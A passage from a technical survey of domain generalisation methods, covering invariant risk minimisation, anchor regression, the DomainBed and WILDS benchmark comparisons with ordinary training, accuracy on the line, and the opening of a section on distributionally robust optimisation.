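An intervention replaces one of the equations. If a worse instrument measures $x_2$, the third equation changes but the second does not, and $x_1$ predicts $y$ as well as before. In the first domain, the causal rule $\hat y=x_1$ has a mean squared error of 10, while the rule fitted to both variables has an error of 0.9. If the variance of the noise in $x_2$ then rises from 1 to 100, the two-variable rule's error rises to about 83 and the causal rule's stays at 10. The causal rule has the lower error only when that variance exceeds 12, so it protects against large changes but is less accurate when changes are small.

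Arjovsky and colleagues state the general result for interventions that keep the label's noise within limits and don't change the label's average given its direct causes. A predictor has the lowest worst-case risk over all such interventions if and only if it uses just the direct causes.

In *A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) treat the causes of a photograph's label as underlying factors rather than individual pixels. They assume that an image arises from core factors, such as an animal's shape, and non-core factors, such as the background, and that only the core factors determine the label. How the factors produce the image and how the core factors determine the label must both be the same in every domain. They prove that a model has the lowest possible loss in a new domain if its predictions depend only on the core factors,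 its loss in the source domain is the lowest possible, and all the new domain's core factors also occur in the source. The last condition is a weaker form of the overlap condition. A cow on a beach meets it if cows of that shape occur in the training data, but a cow of an unfamiliar breed may not.

### Searching for stable variables

Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and co-authors introduced in 2016, looks directly for the causes of the label. Using each subset of the input variables in turn, it fits a regression in every domain and tests whether the prediction errors have the same distribution in all of them. It then keeps only the variables that belong to every subset that passed. This makes the method conservative, and in simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues it rarely gave weight to effects of the label but also rejected most of the true causes.

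With 30 variables there are more than a billion subsets to test. The variables must be quantities that could cause the label, which rules out pixels. The test can also be too strict. In the example above, it would reject the correct subset because the errors of the causal rule have variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) replaces the search with training. Write the network again as $h(g(x))$, with features $g$ and a final classifier $h$. IRM looks for features on which the same classifier is the best possible in every training domain $D_i$:

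$$\min_{g,h}\ \sum_i R_{D_i}(h\circ g)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h\in\arg\min_{h'}R_{D_i}(h'\circ g)\ \text{ for every } i.$$

For squared error and the usual classification loss, the constraint means that examples with the same features have the same average label in every domain. Grass does not meet it in the cow example, because an image with a green background is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other.

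Each constraint contains a minimisation of its own, which makes the problem hard to solve. In practice, Arjovsky and colleagues use a version called IRMv1. It treats the whole network $f$ as the features and fixes the classifier as multiplication by $w=1$:

$$\min_f\ \sum_i\left[R_{D_i}(f)+\beta\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R_{D_i}(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2\right].$$

The derivative shows whether scaling all outputs slightly up or down would lower the loss in domain $i$. A model whose reliance on grass suits the average of the two countries is overconfident in one and underconfident in the other, so the penalty is positive. With $\beta=0$, the method is ERM.

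### Invariant predictors and invariant representations

Feature alignment produces an invariant representation, meaning that the distribution of $g(x)$ is the same in every domain, whereas IRM produces an invariant predictor, meaning that the average label for a given $g(x)$ is the same. Neither property implies the other. The cause $x_1$ has variance 10 in one domain and 20 in the other, so alignment would alter or discard it, although it is the only variable with a stable relation to $y$. Conversely, the alignment that moved two intervals on top of each other gave the domains identical feature distributions but opposite labels.

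Under label shift, as in the pneumonia example, no informative feature of the image has a stable relation to the label, so an invariant predictor could use none of them. The confusion-matrix correction suits this case much better.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on Colored MNIST, a modified set of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped the label at random for 25% of the images. They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of images in one training domain and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images. Shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, so colour is a better predictor than shape in training but a much worse one in the test. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

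| Model | Training domains | Test domain |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Best possible from shape alone | 75 | 75 |

IRM's accuracy came within about six points of that of a model given no colour information. However, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRM's settings using accuracy that included the test domain, and chose ERM's arbitrarily. When Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with random settings and squared error, IRM still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall. But the run that looked best on the training domains had a higher test loss than a model that outputs 0 for every image, so a user who had to choose a run without test labels would have gained nothing.

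The result also depends on how the experimenter divides the data into domains. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) describes another coloured version of the digits, with two colours for each label. One test used four domains, each with a fixed colour per label. The other used two domains, with the colours split 60 to 40 in one and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ERM in either test, while training on greyscale images worked perfectly. Someone who already knows that colour is irrelevant can remove it or vary it at random, as was done with the tumour images, but IRM is meant for cases where nobody knows which feature is unreliable.

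### The number of training domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied how many domains IRM needs when each provides unlimited data. In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every domain, and $k$ others follow bell curves whose centres and spreads vary between domains. If the input is a linear mixture of these features, linear IRM finds the best invariant predictor when the number of domains $N$ exceeds $k$. When $N\le k$, it relies on the varying features.

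In an invented example, there are two training domains and two unstable features, each with variance 1. For positive examples, the features average 3 and 1 in the first domain and 1 and 3 in the second. For negative examples, the signs are reversed. Neither feature has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 4 for positive examples and −4 for negative ones in both domains, so IRM would not rule it out. In a new domain where the features average −1 and −1 for positive examples, the sum averages −2 and points to the wrong label. Each training domain adds one equation that such a combination must satisfy, and each unstable feature adds one unknown, so a third domain would usually rule out any combination of these two features. By this count, the three training hospitals in Camelyon17 would be enough only if two numbers could describe every unstable difference between hospitals.

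Arjovsky and colleagues had proved a related result for regression that requires about $d-r+d/r$ sufficiently different domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ is the number of independent features the model keeps. With ten inputs, a model needs about 19 domains if it keeps one feature and about 7 if it keeps five. They considered this requirement pessimistic because two domains had been enough for Colored MNIST, but that experiment was an easy case because colour was its only unstable feature.

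When the mixture is nonlinear, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the penalised loss. It behaves like the invariant predictor near the training data but like an ERM predictor in domains far from that data. If the unstable features reverse their relation to the label in those domains, its accuracy is close to zero. They prove that such a predictor exists, but not that training would find it. Kamath and colleagues add that the construction needs training domains that barely overlap, so that the features can encode which domain an example came from.

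### A zero penalty without invariance

Kamath and colleagues found a second problem, which no amount of data from similar domains removes. They reduced Colored MNIST to two clues, shape and colour, with labels −1 and 1. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every domain. Colour is wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. They compared ERM with exact IRM and with the version in which the IRMv1 penalty must be zero. The table gives half the mean squared error.

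| Predictor | First training domain | Second training domain | Test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The exact version outputs 0.8 or −0.8 according to shape and ignores colour. The IRMv1 predictor outputs 0.956 or −0.956 when the clues agree and 0.294 or −0.294 when they disagree, with the sign set by shape. It depends on colour more than ERM does. All three predictors have the same accuracy here because shape always decides the sign, so using colour distorts only the model's confidence.

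The penalty misses this because it checks only one scaling factor for all outputs. For squared error it is zero whenever

$$\mathbb E[f(x)^2]=\mathbb E[f(x)\,y].$$

Let $p$ be the share of images with the wrong colour. For the IRMv1 predictor, both sides equal about $0.831-0.661p$. They agree for every $p$, so adding domains with other values of $p$ would not reveal that the predictor uses colour. The added domains would lead training to the right predictor only if they raised the average of $p$ to about 0.29 or more, where ignoring colour gives the lower training loss.

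The failure was milder in neural networks trained on the actual images. IRM and ERM had about the same test loss on this version of the task, and IRM did clearly worse only when the network processed shape and colour separately.

Exact IRM has better guarantees. Kamath and colleagues prove that if there are finitely many possible inputs and the domains vary along a sufficiently regular curve, almost any two training domains are enough to determine which predictors are invariant across the whole family. Continuity of the curve is not sufficient. But the result assumes that the training distributions are known exactly, and estimates from samples are noisy. In one example with three training domains, changing the error rates of the clues by at most half a percentage point made the strict version of the penalty select the predictor that always outputs 0. The weight $\beta$ must therefore be large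 enough to discourage unstable features and small enough to tolerate noise, and there is no principled rule for choosing it.

### Protection against shifts of limited size

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and co-authors published in 2021, gives up full invariance in exchange for a limit on the size of the shift. It needs an anchor, a variable that influences the data from outside and that nothing in the data influences, such as the hospital. Let $r=y-b^\top x$ be the error of a linear prediction, and let $\Pi r$ be the part of the error that the anchor can predict linearly. If the anchor is the hospital, $\Pi r$ is each hospital's average error. The method minimises

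$$\mathbb E[(r-\Pi r)^2]+\gamma\,\mathbb E[(\Pi r)^2].$$

With $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary least squares. As $\gamma$ grows, the method accepts larger errors within hospitals in order to remove differences between them.

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) summarises the guarantee, which applies to linear causal models. The solution has the lowest worst-case risk over shifts that act in the same directions as the anchor and whose mean square is at most $\gamma$ times that of the anchor's effect in training. Setting $\gamma=4$ therefore protects against shifts up to about twice as large as those in the training data. A user can choose $\gamma$ to match the shifts that seem plausible, instead of giving up accuracy to protect against unlimited ones. The guarantee does not cover shifts in directions in which the anchor never moved the data.

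### Synthetic environments from one domain

All the methods described so far need several domains or an anchor. Yang and colleagues showed in October 2026 that a single domain can be enough under stronger assumptions. They assume that $y=f_0(x)+\varepsilon$, where $f_0$ is the causal predictor and the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $f_0(x)$. The average squared error of $f_0$ is then the same for low and high predictions, so the 30% of examples with the lowest predictions should account for 30% of the total squared error.

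Their penalty measures departures from this rule over all thresholds. With $e^2=(y-f(x))^2$, it is the average, over thresholds $s$ drawn from the model's own predictions, of

$$\big(\mathbb E[e^2\,\mathbf 1\{f(x)\le s\}]-\mathbb E[e^2]\,P(f(x)\le s)\big)^2.$$

Giving more weight to examples with low or high predictions creates an artificial domain, called a "synthetic environment". A predictor with zero penalty has the same risk in every such domain. With a finite weight on the penalty, the training objective equals the worst-case risk over these reweightings, minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. Because the reweighting does not change $P(y\mid x)$, this guarantee covers only covariate shift.

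Recovering $f_0$ also requires assuming that no other predictor with zero penalty makes predictions correlated with the noise. The data cannot confirm this assumption, and it fails when all the variables are jointly normal, as they are in either domain of the three-equation example. There, an ordinary regression on $x_1$ and $x_2$ also has zero penalty and has a lower error than $f_0$, so the method would return that regression and keep relying on $x_2$.

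Yang and colleagues deliberately used other noise in their simulations. In one simulation, ERM had a mean squared error of 2.9 without a shift and between 8.9 and 13.9 after changes to a variable caused by the label. Their method's error was about 4.0 with or without a shift, the same as the causal predictor's.

They also tested it on single-cell data, predicting the activity of one gene from that of nine others. The test sets came from 50 experiments that each suppressed a gene outside this group of ten. When trained only on untreated cells, least squares had a worst-case error of 1.11 and the new method 0.74. When the training data also included ten further gene-suppression experiments, the errors were 0.82 for pooled least squares, 0.76 for anchor regression and 0.73 for the new penalty. DRIG, a related method that penalises excess risk across domains, reached 0.69, and combining it with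 the new penalty gave 0.68. These figures are optimistic, because each method used the settings that did best on the test experiments. Yang and colleagues had also picked the 50 experiments on which least squares fitted to untreated cells did worst, which favours methods built for large shifts.

### Results on clinical and social data

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared eight methods, including ERM, IRM and CORAL. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. For chest X-rays, they trained on two American collections, used a third American collection for validation and tested on one from outside the United States. With settings chosen on the training collections, ERM averaged 0.862 over eight findings and IRM 0.857. For pneumonia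 alone, ERM scored 0.718, IRM 0.711 and CORAL 0.756, but CORAL's lead over ERM was smaller than ERM's standard deviation between runs, which was 0.053. A model trained on the foreign collection itself scored 0.841 for pneumonia, well above all three.

The second task was to predict deaths in hospital from data on the first 48 hours of intensive care, with the southern United States as the test region. ERM scored 0.879 there, no worse than a model trained on southern patients, so there was no loss to recover. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a misleading column to the data, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped, including 90% of those in the test region.

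When an average of 10% of the column's entries were wrong in training, ERM fell to 0.305 and the other methods scored between 0.317 and 0.400. All of these scores were worse than chance and far below the 0.879 of a model without the column. When 30% were wrong, ERM scored 0.694 and the best alternative 0.726. At 50% the column carried no information, and ERM was within 0.01 of the best method. In the 10% case, choosing the settings on a validation region where half the entries were wrong raised ERM from 0.305 to 0.678, a larger gain than any change of method produced.

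In these experiments the methods had to find the stable features themselves. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do Causal Predictors Generalize Better to New Domains?*, instead used background knowledge to select the likely causes in 16 prediction tasks, with tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. In every task, models that used all the features were more accurate than models restricted to the causes, in both the original and the new domains. The causal models also lost no less accuracy between domains. These results are compatible with the causal argument, which is that a causal model gives the best result under the worst intervention. They suggest that the shifts in these data were too mild for that protection to make up for the accuracy lost by leaving out the other features, as when the noise of $x_2$ rises but stays below 12.

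Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give two general reasons why ERM often wins on realistic benchmarks. The available domains are usually not enough to identify the invariant features, and even a correct set of invariant features may predict the label poorly. In their skin cancer example, a model restricted to the causes of the disease is safe when patients' skin tones change, but it ignores every symptom. If one symptom looks the same in both populations, a model that includes it is also invariant and probably more accurate. Without target labels, a user may not know whether that symptom has changed.

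A few target labels can be enough to choose between two candidate models. For linear regression with ample source data and a limited change in the inputs, Kostin and colleagues prove that the number needed is of the order of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between the models' target risks. Picking the model with the lower error on the labelled target examples may require about $1/\Delta^2$. For a difference of 0.01, ignoring constants, their procedure needs 100 labels, while the simpler one may need 10,000. If the difference is much smaller than $1/n$ for $n$ target labels, no algorithm can reliably identify the better model. Large shifts tend to increase the difference, so causal knowledge is easiest to use in the cases where it matters most.

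## Why is ordinary training on pooled data hard to beat?

In the clinical comparison described above, no alternative clearly beat ERM on unaltered data, which fits a pattern that became clear in 2020. Earlier papers on domain generalisation had used different networks, data splits and tuning procedures, so it was hard to tell whether a new method or better tuning had raised the accuracy. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore reran well-known methods under identical conditions in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020).

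### DomainBed

The DomainBed test suite began with nine algorithms and seven image datasets. The algorithms are ERM, group DRO, IRM, Mixup (which trains on blends of images from different domains), MLDG (which simulates a shift between the training domains), and four methods that align features across the training domains: CORAL, MMD, DANN and a variant of DANN that aligns each class separately. Two datasets contain handwritten digits, coloured in one and rotated in the other. The others are PACS, VLCS (photographs from four older collections), Terra Incognita (animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations), and Office-Home and DomainNet, which show objects in several visual styles.

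Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each algorithm. They ran the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total. A later version of the paper covers fourteen algorithms.

They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 models:

- Training-domain validation holds back a fifth of each training domain, pools these parts and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This makes sense if the test domain resembles the training domains.
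- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation applies leave-one-domain-out testing to the training domains alone. The settings with the highest average accuracy then produce a final model from all the training domains. This rule treats domains as random draws, as Blanchard and colleagues did.
- Oracle selection uses labels from the test domain. To limit this advantage, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed only one look per combination of settings and fixed the length of training.

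The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the seven datasets.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | Group DRO | Best alternative to ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.2 (CORAL) |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 64.7 (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 69.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 (MMD) |

No method beat ERM by as much as one point, even though the last column picks the winner from eight candidates after the fact.

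With oracle selection, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%, a large difference that doesn't show in these averages. IRM scored lower than ERM on other datasets, including by 5.6 points on DomainNet and 2.5 on PACS, which offset most of its lead. So a user whose problem resembles Colored MNIST could gain a lot from IRM, but only with the right settings. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings by accuracy on the training domains, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on that dataset.

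These scores are averages over all three domains of Colored MNIST, including two in which colour predicts the label well. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that standard algorithms do well when tested on either of these two and badly on the third, where the link between colour and label is reversed. An accuracy of 73% in each of the first two domains and 10% in the third would give the average of 52%.

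Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation gave lower accuracy than validation on familiar domains, although it seems better suited to the problem. ERM's average accuracy fell by 3.2 points, about 2.5 of which came from Colored MNIST, where its accuracy fell from 52.0% to 34.2%. That dataset leaves only two domains for training, so the models used to compare settings were trained on just one, and the settings that suit one domain may not suit two.

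One reason for ERM's success is that earlier papers had compared new methods with a weak version of it. On four datasets, the ERM models in DomainBed beat the best published results for any method by 0.8 to 2.0 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong data augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They note that other methods might benefit from the same improvements. In DomainBed, where those methods used the same networks and augmentation as ERM, their advantage over it almost disappeared.

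### Natural shifts and stronger baselines

The original WILDS experiments gave a similar result for natural shifts. On the tumour images from the fifth hospital, Koh and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 70.3% for ERM, 68.4% for group DRO, 64.2% for IRM and 59.5% for CORAL. None of the three alternatives improved on ERM, though the difference between ERM and group DRO means little because accuracy varied by six to eight points between runs.

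Researchers then found ways to improve ordinary training further, such as weight averaging. A network's weights keep changing slightly until training stops, and averaging them over many late steps produces a single network that depends less on the exact stopping point. Averaged weights also tend to lie in regions where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, which may make the network less sensitive to distribution shift.

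ERM++ (Teterwak et al., 2023) combines weight averaging with better starting weights, a tuned length of training and fuller use of the training data. It raised ERM's accuracy by more than five points on average over five datasets, a much larger gain than any alternative achieved in DomainBed. None of these changes requires knowing which domain an example came from, so a new method that uses them should be compared with a baseline that also does.

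### Several kinds of input

In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. Their benchmark, MMDG-Bench, covers six datasets, 95 combinations of source and target domains, and nine methods, including ERM. They trained 7,402 networks and chose settings by accuracy on the training domains. They concluded that specialised methods offer "only marginal improvements" over ERM.

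Their own results support this for some tasks but not others. The table gives average accuracy in per cent after training on several datasets or domains. The last column gives the accuracy of the same kind of network trained on labelled target data.

| Task | Inputs | ERM | Best specialised method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking actions in a new kitchen | Video, sound | 59.8 | 64.9 | 71.1 |
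| Cooking actions in a new kitchen | Video, sound, motion | 63.0 | 68.1 | 74.5 |
| Actions by humans, animals or cartoon figures | Video, sound | 68.9 | 71.0 | 92.8 |
| Motor faults at a new speed | Vibration, sound | 69.9 | 78.2 | 99.9 |
| Sentiment in a new dataset | Video, sound, text | 65.6 | 66.6 | 75.2 |

The one-point gain on sentiment can fairly be called "marginal", but the 8.3-point gain on motor faults closes more than a quarter of the gap to a model trained on the target, and the 5.1-point gain in the first row closes nearly half of its gap. The gains are also more consistent than the conclusion suggests. Dong and colleagues tested ten combinations of task and inputs with several source domains, and three of the eight specialised methods beat ERM in all ten. One of the three, MOOSA, beat ERM by 3.5 points on average.

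One reason to discount these gains somewhat is that the methods were tuned unequally. Dong and colleagues tried the default settings and ten random alternatives for each method, but they list one to five settings to vary for each specialised method and none for ERM. The result for each specialised method could therefore be the best of eleven configurations, whereas ERM probably had only one. In DomainBed, ERM had 20.

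The gains also depend on the network. When Dong and colleagues replaced the networks that process video and sound with newer transformer models, the best specialised method led ERM by only 0.7 points on the kitchen videos and 1.5 points on the videos of humans, animals and cartoon figures. MOOSA fell behind ERM on both. Its extra training tasks include reconstructing features of one input from another, so its earlier lead may have come from combining the inputs better rather than from handling the shift.

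Adding source domains helped more than changing the method. In the kitchens, ERM with video and sound scored 51.3% when trained in one kitchen and 59.8% when trained in two. For motor faults, training at three speeds instead of one raised the score from 42.6% to 69.9%. Some of these gains may come from having more examples. But some models trained at a single speed did worse at another speed than random guessing among the six conditions, and more recordings at the original speed probably wouldn't fix that.

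The kind of domain matters as well as the number, and an added domain helps most when it contradicts a shortcut that works in the others. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* reports further experiments on Colored MNIST in which another domain was added to the training data. When colour was linked to the label in the same way as in most of the existing domains, accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median. When the link was reversed, as in the difficult test domain, most of the gap disappeared.

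### Accuracy on the line

Better networks and more training also improve accuracy on familiar data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy often rises with it. If we train many models on the same source data and plot each model's OOD accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy, the points lie close to a rising line on many benchmarks. Miller and co-authors described this pattern in 2021 and named it "accuracy on the line".

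Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, define it as follows. Let $A_{\text{in}}(f)$ and $A_{\text{out}}(f)$ be the two accuracies of a model $f$. The property holds if, for some slope $a$ and a small tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{in}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{out}}(f))\big|\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for every model } f.$$

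The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts an accuracy to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near 100%, where a gain of one point removes a large share of the remaining errors. If $a$ is positive, a model that does better than another on the source also does better on the target.

When this relation holds, it explains much of ERM's success. ERM directly targets accuracy on the training distribution, and raising that accuracy also raises accuracy under shift. A penalty for invariance usually lowers accuracy on the training distribution, so it is worthwhile only if it brings a larger gain elsewhere. Choosing settings by accuracy on the training domains also works well in this case, as it did on most of DomainBed.

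Ordinary training on pooled data may be hard to beat for a benign reason, such as the most probable label for each input being the same in every domain (the universal Bayes condition). Some researchers go further and take its strong performance as evidence that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. That conclusion depends on whether the benchmarks contain shifts that would reveal such correlations.

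### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most domain generalisation benchmarks do not expose a model's reliance on spurious features. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to do so, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. A benchmark that still shows accuracy on the line therefore doesn't meet them.

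A related workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition: the spurious correlation must be reversed in the test domain, or its signal must become weak enough relative to the noise. A modest weakening is not enough. In an invented example, shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every domain, and colour does so 90% of the time in training. If colour is right 80% of the time in the test domain, a model that uses only colour still beats one that uses only shape, so the test doesn't show that relying on colour is a problem. If colour is right only 60% of the time, the shape model does better and the test does show the problem.

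Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset in which chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet received one. If a new hospital's test images also come mostly from treated patients, that model will score well there and may outscore a model that relies on the lung itself.

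When Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked the leading datasets, including several from DomainBed and WILDS, most showed accuracy on the line. They call such datasets "misspecified" for testing robustness to spurious correlations. For better tests, they suggest looking for events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

This is a strong objection to treating the benchmarks as proof that spurious correlations are harmless, but the benchmarks are still useful. A dataset that is a poor test for shortcuts can still be a good test for new staining or new cameras. If its shift is typical of what users will face, ERM's high score is a good reason to use ERM. In the chest X-ray example, though, a high average would hide the model's failure on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

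A missing or falling line also does not prove that a spurious correlation is responsible. *Accuracy on the wrong line* shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated. Label noise can also strengthen the effect of spurious correlations on ERM when data is limited, as Qiao and Low find in *Understanding Domain Generalization*.

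### Subsets where the relation reverses

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues asked whether shifts that penalise shortcuts might be present in the standard test sets but hidden by averaging. Their method, OODSelect, looks for test examples on which better models do worse. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each dataset, varying the architecture, starting weights and settings. For each model $i$ and test example $j$, they recorded $z_{ij}=1$ if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong. A subset of $S$ examples corresponds to a list of numbers $s_j$, equal to 1 for the chosen examples and 0 for the others, and model $i$ has the accuracy

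$$A_i(s)=\frac1S\sum_j z_{ij}\,s_j.$$

OODSelect searches for the subset of size $S$ with the lowest correlation between $A_i(s)$ and the models' in-distribution accuracy, after transforming both with $\Phi^{-1}$. There are too many subsets to check each one, so the method lets each $s_j$ take any value between 0 and 1, adds a penalty if the values don't sum to $S$, and optimises them by gradient descent.

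The table lists the largest subsets for which Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tumour images, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS photographs | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
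| Tumour images, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.85 on the full test set and −0.46 on the subset of 55,000. This is the only dataset whose reported subset is more than half the test set.

With only two models, the method could easily create the reversals it looks for. Suppose that, out of 100 images, the stronger model gets 20 right that the weaker one gets wrong, and gets ten wrong that the weaker one gets right. Its accuracy is ten points higher, but if we drop those 20 images, it is worse on the remaining 80. Any two models that make different mistakes have such a subset, whether or not either uses a shortcut.

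With thousands of models, a reversal requires the better ones to fail on the same examples. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by using 60% of the models to choose the subset, another 20% to tune the search and the rest to measure the correlation. If the mistakes had been random, the reversal should have disappeared in the new models, but it persisted, though it was weaker when those models came from different architecture families. Random subsets of the same size kept a positive correlation. Chance differences between models are therefore unlikely to explain the reversal.

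However, the check tested new models on the same examples. It shows that better models tend to fail on these images, but not that they would fail on new images of the same kind. A stricter test would describe the subset in advance, for instance by a clinical finding, and then look for the reversal in fresh data. Chest X-rays provide some leads for such a description, since the chosen subset differs modestly from the full test set in the share of patients with certain lung-lining conditions and with medical devices such as tubes. For example, one group of lung-lining conditions makes up 68% of the subset and 61% of the full set by the paper's measure. For the photographs, automatically generated descriptions of the subsets were too inconsistent to be useful.

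Wrong labels could also cause a reversal. In a task with two classes, a model that is right 90% of the time matches a wrong label 10% of the time, while a model that is right 70% of the time matches it 30% of the time. A subset of mislabelled images would therefore show a reversal even without a spurious correlation. To rule out general difficulty, including label noise, as the cause, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues examined the images that most models got wrong and found correlations near zero. This is partly because almost no model gets the very hardest images right, so there is almost no variation to correlate. For the 5,000 to 10,000 hardest chest X-rays, the correlation was between −0.37 and −0.44, so label errors could explain some of the effect there.

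One result counts against label errors as the whole explanation. General vision-language models, which were not specifically trained on the source data, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected images. If the labels were simply wrong, better general models should have scored lower too. This suggests that the reversal comes from something models learn from the source. But Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues point out that the general models may have seen these public datasets before, and that the source images are also outside those models' intended training distribution.

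The size of a reversed subset is also of little use for judging the size of the harm. A correlation of −0.46 could reflect a steep fall in accuracy or a very slight one. Not every image in the subset has to show the reversal, because much of it can be images on which all models do equally well. The preprint's abstract stated that the positive correlation "is often" a product of averaging, and the conference version suitably weakened this to "can be".

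### Information from the test domain

Comparisons with ERM can also be misleading if information about the test domain reaches the model before the test. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu and colleagues (2024) identify pretraining on labelled images and oracle model selection as two ways this happens.

Most networks in these benchmarks start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When photographs are the held-out domain in PACS, the network has already learned from many similar images. In DomainBed, ERM reached 97.8% accuracy on the photographs, 78.0% on the cartoons and 79.1% on the sketches. Photographs may be easier to classify, but the pretraining makes it hard to tell how much of the 97.8% is generalisation to an unseen domain. Yu and colleagues recommend starting from random weights or from pretraining without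 labels, which is less realistic for someone who wants the most accurate model but gives a cleaner test of what a method learns from its training domains.

Oracle selection can distort the ranking of methods more directly, because some methods gain far more from it than others, as IRM did on Colored MNIST. Yu and colleagues also recommend testing on several domains, because settings chosen to suit one domain are less likely to suit all the others.

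A user without labels for the target data might try to predict how accurate each model will be on it. *ODP-Bench* (2025) finds that current prediction methods fail when the groups in the data differ by a strong spurious correlation. On single categories of PACS, which don't have such a correlation, the predicted and true rankings of the models agreed fairly well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. The predictions are thus least reliable under strong spurious correlations, where accuracy on the training domains is also most likely to be misleading.

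A few labels from the difficult cases may not solve the problem either. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), validation accuracy averaged over groups was much higher than test accuracy for all the corrected models. The validation data contained only two examples from the smallest groups, so a long search could find a model that classified both correctly by luck. If each model has an even chance on each example, about five out of 20 will get both right.

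## What does robustness to every nearby distribution protect against?

Domain generalisation needs several training domains to show how the data can vary, but DRO can work with one because the user decides in advance which variations to guard against. Training then minimises $\max_{Q\in\mathcal U}R_Q(h)$, the largest risk over the ambiguity set $\mathcal U$.

Early work defined $\mathcal U$ by a few averages, as in the shopkeeper's problem with a known mean and variance of demand. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) points out that very different distributions can share the same averages, so such a set always includes implausible ones. Many later methods instead define $\mathcal U$ as the set of all distributions within some distance $r$, the radius, of the training data. At radius zero, DRO is the same as ERM. How we measure distance determines which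 shifts a larger radius protects against.

### Reweighting the training examples

An f-divergence measures how unevenly we would have to weight the training distribution $P$ to turn it into another distribution $Q$. With weights $w=Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$, it is

$$D_f(Q,P)=\mathbb E_P[f(w)],$$

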